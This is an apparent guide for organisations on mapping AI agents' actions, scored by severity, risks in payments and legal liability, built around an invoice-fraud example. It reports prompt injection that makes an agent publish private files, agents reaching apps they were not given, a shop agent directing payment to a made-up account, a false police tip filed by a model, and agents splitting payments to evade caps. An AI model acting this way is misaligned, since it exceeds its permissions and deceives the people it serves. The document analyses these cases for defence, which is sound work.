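Averaging the four scores would hide the danger of the edit, since its rarity would offset its severity. It is safer to keep the scores separate, rank actions first by severity and reversibility, and then use scale and autonomy to order those that are still close. The agent as a whole takes the rating of its worst action, as a system does under NIST's 2004 standard. *Recursive Governance* instead adds up an agent's tools, weighted by severity class, and caps how much the number of tools can contribute. This total may help a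 bank compare hundreds of agents, but an agent with many modest tools can score about the same as one with a single very dangerous tool.

### Following chains of steps

A table of single actions will miss harm that comes from combining them. Doshi and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar agent that has three tools, which list events, update events and send email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why, disclosing the appointment. All three tools work as designed, and no attacker is involved.

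They also cite a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which hostile instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them in a public project. Reading the files and publishing code were each a normal part of the agent's work, but doing one after the other caused the harm.

A chart of which tool passes data to which is less helpful for language model agents than for ordinary software, because a tool's output usually joins everything else in the model's context, where it can influence any later step. Six functions give 30 ordered pairs, nearly all of them possible, and the number of longer sequences grows quickly.

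A team can keep the work manageable by first marking the high-stakes actions and the sources, meaning any tools that bring in private data or text from outsiders. For each pair of source and action, it then asks what would happen if content from the source determined whether and how the agent took the action. IMDA recommends a similar method called taint tracing, in which engineers map how untrusted data can move through a system's workflows.

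For the invoice agent, the most important source is the mailbox, because anyone can write to it. One chain runs as follows:

1. The agent reads an email that appears to come from a supplier and announces a new bank account.
2. It looks up the supplier's record and finds that the name matches.
3. It replaces the account number.
4. It matches the supplier's next genuine invoice to a genuine purchase order and schedules the payment.
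5. The accounting system pays the fraudster on Friday.

The first two steps only read data, and the fourth is what the manufacturer wants the agent to do. Someone reviewing step 4 would see a correct invoice, a correct amount and an approved supplier. The chain also continues outside the agent, because the false account number stays in the supplier's record. A clerk who paid the same supplier by hand the following week would also send the money to the fraudster. The team should therefore follow changes into any system that reads the altered record, and stop only where a person or a separate check would verify the record independently, for example by phoning the supplier.

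A second source is the supplier records, which hold contacts and bank details. If the agent can read all of them and email any supplier, a confusing query from one supplier could lead the agent to reveal another's details. This could happen even if the agent has no write access apart from email.

### Risk factors, capabilities and unsafe control actions

Organisations can use published approaches to scoring instead of inventing their own. Three of these cover much of what is needed, and they would give quite different results for the invoice agent.

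The simplest approach is IMDA's list of risk factors. Besides the action space, autonomy and access to external systems, an organisation considers how much error the business area can tolerate, how many business processes depend on the agent, and whether the agent can keep sensitive data in memory between sessions. To judge likelihood, it considers how complex the task is, whether an outside party runs the agent, and how many agents interact. A manager could go through the list in an hour and would correctly identify the invoice agent as risky. But the factors describe the agent as a whole, so Osei would not learn from them that changing bank details is the worst thing the agent can do.

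Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They developed it at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university. They look for risks in three places: an agent's components, such as its model and tools; the design of the system around it, such as access controls; and its capabilities, meaning the kinds of action it can take by itself. Capabilities include executing code, managing files and data, making business transactions and communicating officially on an organisation's behalf.

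They prefer capabilities to tools as the unit of analysis because several search tools do much the same thing, while one GitHub server lets an agent do many different things. Separate rules for every tool would be slow to write and soon out of date. People without technical training also find it easier to discuss an agent's ability to make payments than the name of a software function.

ARC lists possible risks for each capability. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and must put controls in place for those that reach the organisation's thresholds. In one hypothetical example, a research agent starts with 38 applicable risks. The company sets thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks that require 17 controls. In another, an agent that builds web apps starts with 48 risks and ends with 25, partly because its more cautious company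 sets a lower threshold for likelihood.

The thresholds save effort, but they could screen out the invoice agent's most serious risk. A team might reasonably score a wrong change of bank details 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, which is below the likelihood threshold in both examples. A better rule would keep every risk with the highest impact, however unlikely it seems. ARC's categories are also broad. Correcting an address and replacing a bank account both count as managing files and data, so the team has to separate them itself. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that risks from combining capabilities may remain after a team applies the controls, so someone would have to find the fraud chain another way.

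Engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) mainly to find unsafe interactions between components. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that the method assumes these interactions can cause accidents even when no component has failed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA for agents because security problems often arise in the same way.

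Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom. Third, they identify unsafe commands by asking whether each command could cause harm if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they work out the scenarios in which those unsafe commands would occur. The table applies the third step to two of the invoice agent's actions.

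| | Schedule payments | Change bank details |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing when needed** | A supplier goes unpaid and stops deliveries | The supplier has moved banks, and payments go to a closed account |
| **Given when unsafe** | The agent pays a duplicate or false invoice | A fraudster's account replaces the supplier's |
| **Wrong time or order** | The agent pays before the goods arrive | The change takes effect before anyone has confirmed it with the supplier |
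| **Stops too soon or lasts too long** | The agent stops halfway through a batch and leaves some suppliers unpaid | A temporary account stays on record after the supplier has closed it |

An ordinary list of risks would probably leave out two rows of this table. The first row covers harm from doing nothing, which people overlook because they tend to imagine an agent doing something wrong. An organisation that blocked every change of bank details to prevent fraud would cause this kind of harm. The timing row shows that the same edit can be unsafe on Wednesday but safe on Thursday, after a phone call.

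STPA also covers the people in charge. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to an AI system and includes an engineer's power to shut the model down. The engineer could shut it down too late, after it had refused several commands, or too early, before it was clear that anything was wrong. For the invoice agent, acting too late would mean disabling its account on Friday evening, after the payments had gone out.

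To adapt the method to agents, Doshi and colleagues started with the people an agent affects, listed what each of them values and defined losses from those values. The calendar user values privacy, while the other attendees value prompt notice of changes. The resulting requirements are in tension, since one limits what the agent may put in an email and the other requires it to send one. The researchers turned both into exact rules and checked them in a mathematical model of the system. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none among the sequences it explored once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. These are early results from a model of one small agent, and the approach needs reliable labels on data and tools, which MCP servers are not yet required to provide.

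*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls methods like STPA rigorous but labour-intensive, and examines what can go wrong when a language model helps with them. One hazard is that a tampered system description could steer the analysis. This matters for action maps because tool descriptions often come from suppliers. If a model drafts the scores, a reassuring description could lead it to understate a tool's risk.

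STPA does not rank hazards by probability either, so it can produce a long list without showing where to begin. The approaches work best together. An organisation could use IMDA's factors to choose which agents to examine closely, score each of those agents' actions, and reserve STPA for the few actions with the highest severity. For the invoice agent, those would be the actions involving bank details and payments.

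### What public tools let agents do

Stein provides the broadest picture of available tools, which can help an organisation drawing its first map see whether its agents are unusual. The data cover MCP servers that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry and found 73,338 possible servers. After removing duplicates and servers that no user had starred, Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. The same model then classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and each server as narrow or general-purpose. Stein could obtain download counts for 3,854 of the servers.

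Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could act. Perception tools were mostly narrow. So the tools that can change things often have the fewest built-in limits.

If every published tool counts equally, only 36% are action tools and 14% are general-purpose. Developers have published many narrow tools for reading data, but they download a smaller number of powerful tools far more often. The length of a tool list is therefore a poor guide for an organisation to how much an agent can do.

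Stein checked the model's classifications against human raters. The raters agreed with the model on 81% of tools when sorting them into perception, reasoning and action, with a kappa of 0.7, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether a server was narrow or general-purpose, agreement was 72% and kappa only 0.3. The classification behind the rise in action tools is therefore more reliable than the one behind the rise in general-purpose ones. Staff filling in a map will probably also disagree about what counts as general-purpose. It may help to ask the more concrete question of whether a tool could reach a system that nobody has written down.

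Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because somebody can install a server that no agent ever calls. Stein had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server. The counts omit private tools and servers that run remotely, which probably include many of the tools businesses rely on. Downloads also grew from a small base, rising from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Software development accounted for 90% of server downloads, so the trend mainly describes programmers.

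To estimate stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used a US survey of how much workers' decisions affect other people, money or reputation. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, with finance as an exception. But an occupation is only a rough guide to what a tool does. Stein found that medical tools, for example, tended to process images rather than authorise prescriptions. Within a company, an agent can also carry higher stakes than its user's job suggests. A clerk's agent with access to bank details may reach more money than a director's agent that writes summaries.

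### What agents do with their tools

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines actual use, based on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers using the company's models through its public programming interface. Anthropic's Claude model scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores.

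Most calls were low-risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy, and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The riskiest groups tended to involve security, financial transactions and medical information. Only a few calls combined high risk with high autonomy.

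About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

That last figure is reassuringly low, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls. A rate per call can also sound safer than a rate per task, because an agent makes many calls in one task. At 0.8% per call, an agent that made 40 calls per session would take an irreversible action about once every three sessions. Real agents will differ, since irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

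Claude's scores also have weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. The scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. For example, a risk of 2.2 for autonomous trading seems low, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. Manual checks found that Claude had sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. But a customer may review an agent's work in a system Anthropic can't see.

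The most important limitation for mapping is that the researchers could not link calls into sequences. The fraud against the invoice agent would have appeared to them as several ordinary reads, one small edit and a routine payment. An organisation can avoid this problem with its own agents by logging whole sessions.

More recently, *AgentLogs* (2026) collected 28.5 million tool calls from coding agents that run on GitHub's cloud service, almost all of them GitHub's own Copilot agent. Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 calls. File operations made up 39.9% of calls and shell commands 37.4%. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, so an agent with one can start almost any other program on the machine.

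Agents also use the shell when they work for people who are not professional programmers. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes workshops for people who curate scientific databases, where 47% of 5,816 calls went through a shell. The agents used it to fetch papers, query a biology service and run scripts. The sample is small and comes from one coding product, but it suggests that office staff who adopt such products will also give their agents a shell, perhaps without realising it.

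Anthropic's figures on human involvement may also be out of date, because they describe late 2025 and early 2026, and the company has since changed how its coding product asks for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier now screens tool calls on most individual and team plans instead of prompting the user, and tries to block calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An organisation that scored an agent's autonomy before such a change would need to score it again.

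### Tools that can reach almost anything

General-purpose tools are the main difficulty in mapping, because listing them can badly understate what an agent can do. Suppose the manufacturer's accounting software had no MCP server, and an engineer gave the invoice agent a browser with a saved login instead. The register entry would shrink from several tools to one or two, but the agent could now do anything the login allowed, which might include creating suppliers, changing payment approvals or downloading the payroll.

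A code tool lets an agent write a small program for whatever the listed tools do not cover, so the agent can in effect make its own tools. Stein warns that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents routinely do this.

Agents sometimes use access that nobody meant them to have. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks where agents were given certain apps but could also reach others. In one test condition, agents read from an app outside the given set in 76.4% of runs and wrote to one in 23.9%. Most of the writes were well-meant, typically an email or text to the person who had requested the task, and nearly all succeeded. The tasks were simulated, so the rates may not carry over to a workplace. Still, a map that listed only the apps in the task description would have missed a write in almost a quarter of these runs.

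ARC partly addresses this by treating code execution and computer use as separate capabilities, which at least flags the agent for attention. But the label doesn't show whether a browser can reach only a news site or also the company's bank. For general-purpose tools, the team has to map what the tool can reach. For a shell, the team finds out which user account it runs under, which files that account can open, which keys and passwords those files contain, and which systems the shell can reach over the network. For a browser, the team checks which logins are saved, what each one permits, and whether anything stops the agent from visiting other sites. Every key or login found this way adds actions to the map, and the tool is given the highest score among them.

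At first, nearly every agent with a shell or a browser will then get the top score, particularly where agents run on employees' own laptops, and a map that is all red doesn't help anyone set priorities. But the score depends on the agent's surroundings, so changing them can lower it. A shell in an isolated environment with no keys and no network access can damage little beyond its own files, while the same shell on a finance manager's laptop may be able to reach the payment system. Two agents with the same tools can therefore deserve opposite ratings, and the map shows what would have to change to lower the higher one.

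Logs can help to fill in the map by showing which sites an agent has visited and which commands it has run, but they don't show everything it could do. An agent that has never opened the payroll system may still have a login for it. Doshi and colleagues avoid this problem by focusing on agents built for one task, because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements hard to write. Many organisations will want general-purpose agents anyway, so the map should have an entry for "reach unknown", which the team treats as high-stakes until an engineer has checked the environment the agent runs in.

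## Where agents touch money

An agent can cost its organisation money without a payment tool, by setting a price or starting a server. A search limited to payment permissions would miss both.

| What the agent does | What can go wrong | Whether the money comes back |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays** | Pays twice, pays the wrong amount or pays a false invoice | Usually, from a supplier that wants more orders; rarely, from a fraudster |
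| **Refunds** | Refunds goods that nobody returned, or sends the refund to the wrong person | Seldom, because most sums are too small to chase |
| **Buys** | Orders the wrong item, quantity or service | Often, if the seller accepts returns; rarely for tickets or custom goods |
| **Trades** | Buys the wrong asset, or repeats an order | The firm can sell the asset again, but only at the market price |
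| **Sets prices** | Sells below cost or gives everyone a discount | Rarely, once customers have their goods |
| **Changes payee details** | Sends later payments to a fraudster | Staff can correct the record, but may not recover the money |
| **Uses computing services** | Repeats a task endlessly or leaves servers running | Only if the provider agrees to waive the bill |

When an agent makes a mistaken payment, the chance of recovering the money depends on the payment method. A cardholder can dispute a purchase through the bank that issued the card. A bank can ask another bank to return a transfer, but a fraudster may have moved the money within minutes. A cryptocurrency transfer is generally final unless the recipient chooses to send the money back.

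Pricing and computing losses build up from small amounts. If an agent prices a product $8 too low and customers place 5,000 orders before anyone notices, the seller loses $40,000, even though no single order looks unusual. An agent stuck in a loop that spends $4 a minute on computing runs up a bill of $14,880 between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday.

Anthropic documented a small loss of its own in 2025, when its Claude model ran a shop in the company's office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into giving them discount codes. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic later reported better results with newer models, which it credited partly to a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting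 a price. Criminals have caused larger losses. Stein cites cases in which they manipulated agents into sending cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### How many public tools can make payments

Stein counted 47 public MCP servers able to make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. Public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, from roughly 4,900 to 177,000. The comparison is rough because the first count is of servers and the second is of tools, but it suggests that developers built payment tools at about the same pace as other tools.

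The classification behind the count is only moderately reliable. A language model read each server's documentation and scored it from 0 to 4. A server scored 0 if it had nothing to do with payments, 1 if it could only show payment information, 2 if it could create a payment request, 3 if it could pay through a service such as Stripe, and 4 if it could pay directly, for example on a blockchain. Six human raters agreed with the model 83% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42. Raw agreement can be high because most servers have no payment function.

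It is also unclear which scores the total includes. In the text, Stein describes the servers as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to "any tools for payments", so the total may include some servers that only display invoices. It may also leave out many servers that can make payments, because the model's instructions gave a tool for controlling a whole computer as an example of a score of 0. An agent with that tool and a saved bank login could pay anyone.

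The monitoring was part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which wanted early signs of how agents might change payments. Cryptocurrency was a particular concern because it has less regulatory oversight and fewer ways to reverse a payment. A tool that gives agents a wallet at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025, months before Coinbase announced an agent wallet on its website. Stein also suggests that many agents could start a bank run by withdrawing deposits at once, but describes such risks as mostly theoretical. The counts can help a regulator decide which firms to question, but they don't measure how much money agents move.

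### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Consumers have started to let agents shop for them. According to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), Meta told investors in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged more than $200.

When a person clicks "buy", the merchant and the bank treat the click as evidence that the person wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the customer authorised. At its launch in September 2025, AP2 had separate mandates for the customer's intent, the cart and the payment (PYMNTS, *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*). Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays.

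AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants a certain pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, and who won't be there when it does. A card purchase would go as follows:

1. The customer tells a shopping agent what to buy. The agent repeats back what it has understood and drafts two "open" mandates, which set conditions such as the item, the budget and the card to use.
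2. A "trusted surface" shows the customer these conditions. This is a screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved. The customer approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The price falls to $95, and the merchant sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the shoes and the total.
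4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that checkout. They are tied to it by a hash, a short code computed from the checkout's contents that changes if anyone alters them.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the customer's card. The provider checks the payment against the customer's conditions and releases a credential for it.
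6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate. Its payment processor confirms that the credential covers this purchase and passes the transaction to the bank that issued the card.
7. The bank approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer for more proof. If the bank approves, the merchant can send the shoes, and the agent receives receipts.
8. Settlement then happens through the ordinary card system. The card network works out what the banks owe each other, and the merchant typically has its money within a few days.

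If the customer is present, they approve the final checkout themselves, so the agent doesn't need open mandates.

In step 6, the merchant accepts the purchase only if the signatures are valid, every condition the customer set is met, and

hash(checkout received) = hash recorded in the mandate.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to carry out these checks, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to the shopping agent. The specification treats any agent in the transaction as a potential attacker. IMDA calls this approach bounding by design, and AP2 applies it across several companies.

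### What a mandate proves

Mastercard developed a similar scheme with Google, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), which is still a draft (version 0.1). A purchase made while the customer is absent has three signed layers. The first links the customer's identity and card to a key on the customer's device, and lasts about a year. The customer uses that key to sign the second layer, which sets the limits and names the agent's key. This layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the third layer, which contains the final purchase and lasts about five minutes. The payment network and the merchant each receive only the part of the third layer that they need. They can trace the agent's purchase back to the customer by checking the signatures in turn.

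In one of Mastercard's examples, a customer instructs an agent to buy a racket and some balls for less than $300 from a named shop. Software can enforce the limits on amount, payee and merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. Unless the customer has listed the exact items allowed, the agent could buy a racket of the wrong size for $290 and still have a valid mandate.

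A valid mandate is good evidence that someone with the customer's key agreed to certain limits, that a particular agent acted under them and that nobody altered the purchase afterwards. It does not show that the agent chose well, since the agent may have overlooked a cheaper seller or believed a fake review. In AP2, the agent also drafts the conditions that the customer signs, so a customer who doesn't read them carefully may authorise the agent's misunderstanding.

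Limits that cover several purchases are harder to enforce because somebody has to keep a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the first three purchases cost $70, $100 and $90, a fourth costing $60 would break the limit, even though it is small and the card credential still works. EMVCo (2026), the body that manages the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft in September that proposes shared "Intent Services", which merchants, banks and other participants could use to look up what a customer had authorised and keep track of it over time.

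When something goes wrong, a mandate provides evidence, but the card networks' rules and the law determine who bears the loss. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, wrote in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Verifiable Intent would give everyone an audit trail for resolving disputes "quickly and fairly". However, Mastercard's own draft leaves dispute resolution out of scope. AP2 also leaves out the details of how to use mandates to settle a dispute.

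Both schemes are still changing. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. One of the Alliance's working groups, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as the starting point for shared specifications.

These schemes were designed mainly for shopping, and AP2 started with card payments, so they would not yet suit an agent that pays suppliers by bank transfer. The manufacturer with the invoice agent could still use the idea by having a purchasing manager sign each purchase order, which would include the supplier's account number. The payment software would then block payments to any other account. If the signed order named only the supplier, the software could still approve a payment to a fraudster's account.

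### How older financial controls carry over

Most of the controls that companies already use against careless and dishonest staff also work on agents, provided that the agents do not run those controls.

Separation of duties means nobody can complete a risky transaction alone. One clerk maintains supplier records, another approves invoices and a third releases payments. A thief then needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake has to get past more than one person. The invoice agent combines these roles, because it can change a supplier's bank details, match the supplier's next invoice and schedule the payment.

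Suppose that each clerk would miss 5% of false bank details. The chance that two clerks both miss the same one is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did).

If the clerks judge independently, the chance that both miss the false details is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. If one agent does both jobs and misses false details as often as a clerk, the second 0.05 becomes close to 1, because an agent that accepted the fraudulent email is unlikely to flag the record it has just changed. The chance rises to about one in 20, even though the company's procedures still show two steps.

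Splitting the work between two agents with separate accounts would limit what a thief could do with one stolen key. It would help less against deception if both agents used the same model and read the same email. Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every agent built on it. The second check should therefore rely on different evidence, such as a call to the phone number the company had on file before the email arrived. The separation also fails if one employee can instruct both agents.

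Dual approval requires two people to agree to the same payment. An agent that prepared the payment should not count as one of the two approvers. The approvers also need a list of payee accounts that have changed since the last payment run, because a diverted payment would otherwise look correct.

Banks can also check the payee. The UK's Confirmation of Payee and the euro area's Verification of Payee compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. This could catch the invoice fraud, unless the fraudster had opened an account in a similar name. In the euro area, a business can opt out of the check when it submits payments in batches, so a company that pays in weekly batches should find out whether it has opted out. The payment software should hold any mismatched payment itself, because an agent that receives the warning might find a reason to ignore it.

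Transaction caps limit a loss whatever its cause, but an agent could get around a cap of $10,000 per payment by splitting $40,000 into five payments of $8,000. It might do this without bad intent, because the cap blocked a genuine invoice. A company also needs caps on total payments per payee and per day, enforced by software that keeps the running totals.

Reconciliation means comparing a company's records with independent ones. Comparing the manufacturer's ledger with its bank statement would not expose the invoice fraud, since both would show the same payment to the same account. The supplier's statement would expose it by showing the invoice as unpaid. Many companies reconcile monthly, which gives a fraudster weeks to divert further payments. Software can do most of the comparison every day, but the agent that made the payments should not be involved, because it could misread the same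 invoice again.

### What regulators said in 2026

In July 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) called for tougher AI rules as agents spread in banking, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). By October, it was planning a framework to cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and how transactions are executed, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

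The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Firms have to work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. A product that doesn't need it at launch may need it later as its functions change, which is another reason to review an agent whenever it gains a tool.

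O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, and has given firms examples of good and poor practice. A firm and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when an agent does the work, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). But this principle does not settle whether a bank must repay a customer whose own agent paid the wrong person.

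### Who bears the loss

Payment law depends heavily on whether the customer authorised the payment. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the agent stayed within its instructions but chose badly, the payment probably counts as authorised, so the customer would have to seek redress from the seller or the agent's provider. The customer has a stronger claim against the bank if the agent exceeded its limits or an attacker took control of it. A signed mandate would help show which of these had happened.

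Separate British rules cover people who are tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The scheme protects consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so a manufacturer that pays millions to suppliers would not qualify.

These rules assume that the fraudster deceived a customer. It is much less clear what happens if the fraudster deceived only the customer's agent. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, raises the question of who should bear that loss and argues that regulation has yet to catch up. One could argue that deceiving the agent is the same as deceiving the customer. A bank could reply that the customer chose to rely on software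 the bank had no chance to vet.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive also separates authorised payments from unauthorised ones, and usually limits a customer's loss from a lost or stolen card to €50. In November 2025, EU legislators agreed on replacement rules that would also require refunds for customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. That refund would not apply if a fake supplier deceived a customer's agent.

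In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. This protection does not cover transfers made by a person the consumer gave access to the account, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule was written with people in mind. If courts applied this exception to agents, a consumer who had given an agent a bank login could have to bear losses from the agent's transfers.

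American businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a business generally bears the loss from a payment order if its bank accepted the order in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The bank that receives the money may also rely on the account number alone if it does not know that the name and number identify different people. If the manufacturer using the invoice agent were American, it would probably bear the loss from the diverted payments, because its own agent would have sent the orders with valid credentials.

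## Where agents affect people

A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may never learn that an agent was involved, and so may not complain as a supplier eventually will when an agent fails to pay it. Organisations therefore can't rely on complaints to reveal agents' mistakes about people, and have to work out for themselves where agents can seriously affect people.

An agent can affect people by making or influencing decisions about them, such as whether to interview them, lend to them or pay them a benefit. It can also handle their personal data, or act on them directly by sending a message, changing a booking or reporting them to someone. In July 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a police site on unsolved murders, as the company disclosed in October.

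An agent can affect people who have never dealt with the organisation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises companies that build agents to list each agent's actions, data and connected systems, and everyone whose rights it can affect. Its examples of affected people include the recipient of an agent's email and the holder of an account that an agent changes through an outside service. The invoice agent's list would include the suppliers' staff, whose names and phone numbers appear in its mailbox.

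### Three legal tests

The EU's AI Act already classifies some AI systems that affect people as high-risk, mainly according to their purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry covers filtering applications, evaluating candidates, allocating tasks, monitoring performance and dismissing staff. Essential services include credit checks on individuals and decisions on public benefits and healthcare. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

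A high-risk system remains high-risk under the EU AI Act even if a person makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight because the system is high-risk. For employers, Angene (2026) writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the question is whether a tool materially influences the decision. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, that is, automatically evaluate their personal characteristics. Ranking job applicants would probably count as profiling.

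Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

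An agent that only makes recommendations can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. In SCHUFA (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. By that reasoning, an organisation can't avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the agent suggests, though what makes human review effective is less clear.

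US federal agencies apply a third test, set out in an April 2025 OMB memorandum. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to employment, housing, credit or government services. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies judged that 445 uses in the 2025 federal inventory met this definition.

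The memorandum does not bind private companies, but its wording suits agents well because it covers actions as well as decisions. For example, an agent that cancels someone's housing appointment may cause them to lose the home, even though it made no formal decision about them.

### Which EU duties apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would need were not ready. Many guides still give 2 August 2026 as the date for nearly everything in the Act, but that date no longer applies to the high-risk rules. The table follows the amended text, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and adds the dates for marking content from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

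| Duty under the AI Act | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoid banned practices, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities** | 2 February 2025 | Applies; a ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent joined the list on 2 December 2026 |
| **Rules for makers of general-purpose models** | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
| **Tell people when they are interacting with AI** | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
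| **Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it** | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Applies |
| **High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring, credit and benefits** | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| **High-risk duties for AI in regulated products** | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus did not postpone any of it. Discrimination law already applies too. An employer that uses an agent to reject applicants can therefore break the law today, even though the AI Act's rules on hiring systems do not apply for another year.

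Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. That right probably has little practical effect until December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself.

If a type of system is lawfully on the market before the relevant cut-off date, its provider can keep supplying it without meeting the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. This exemption may not last long for agents, because their developers often change the model, the tools or both.

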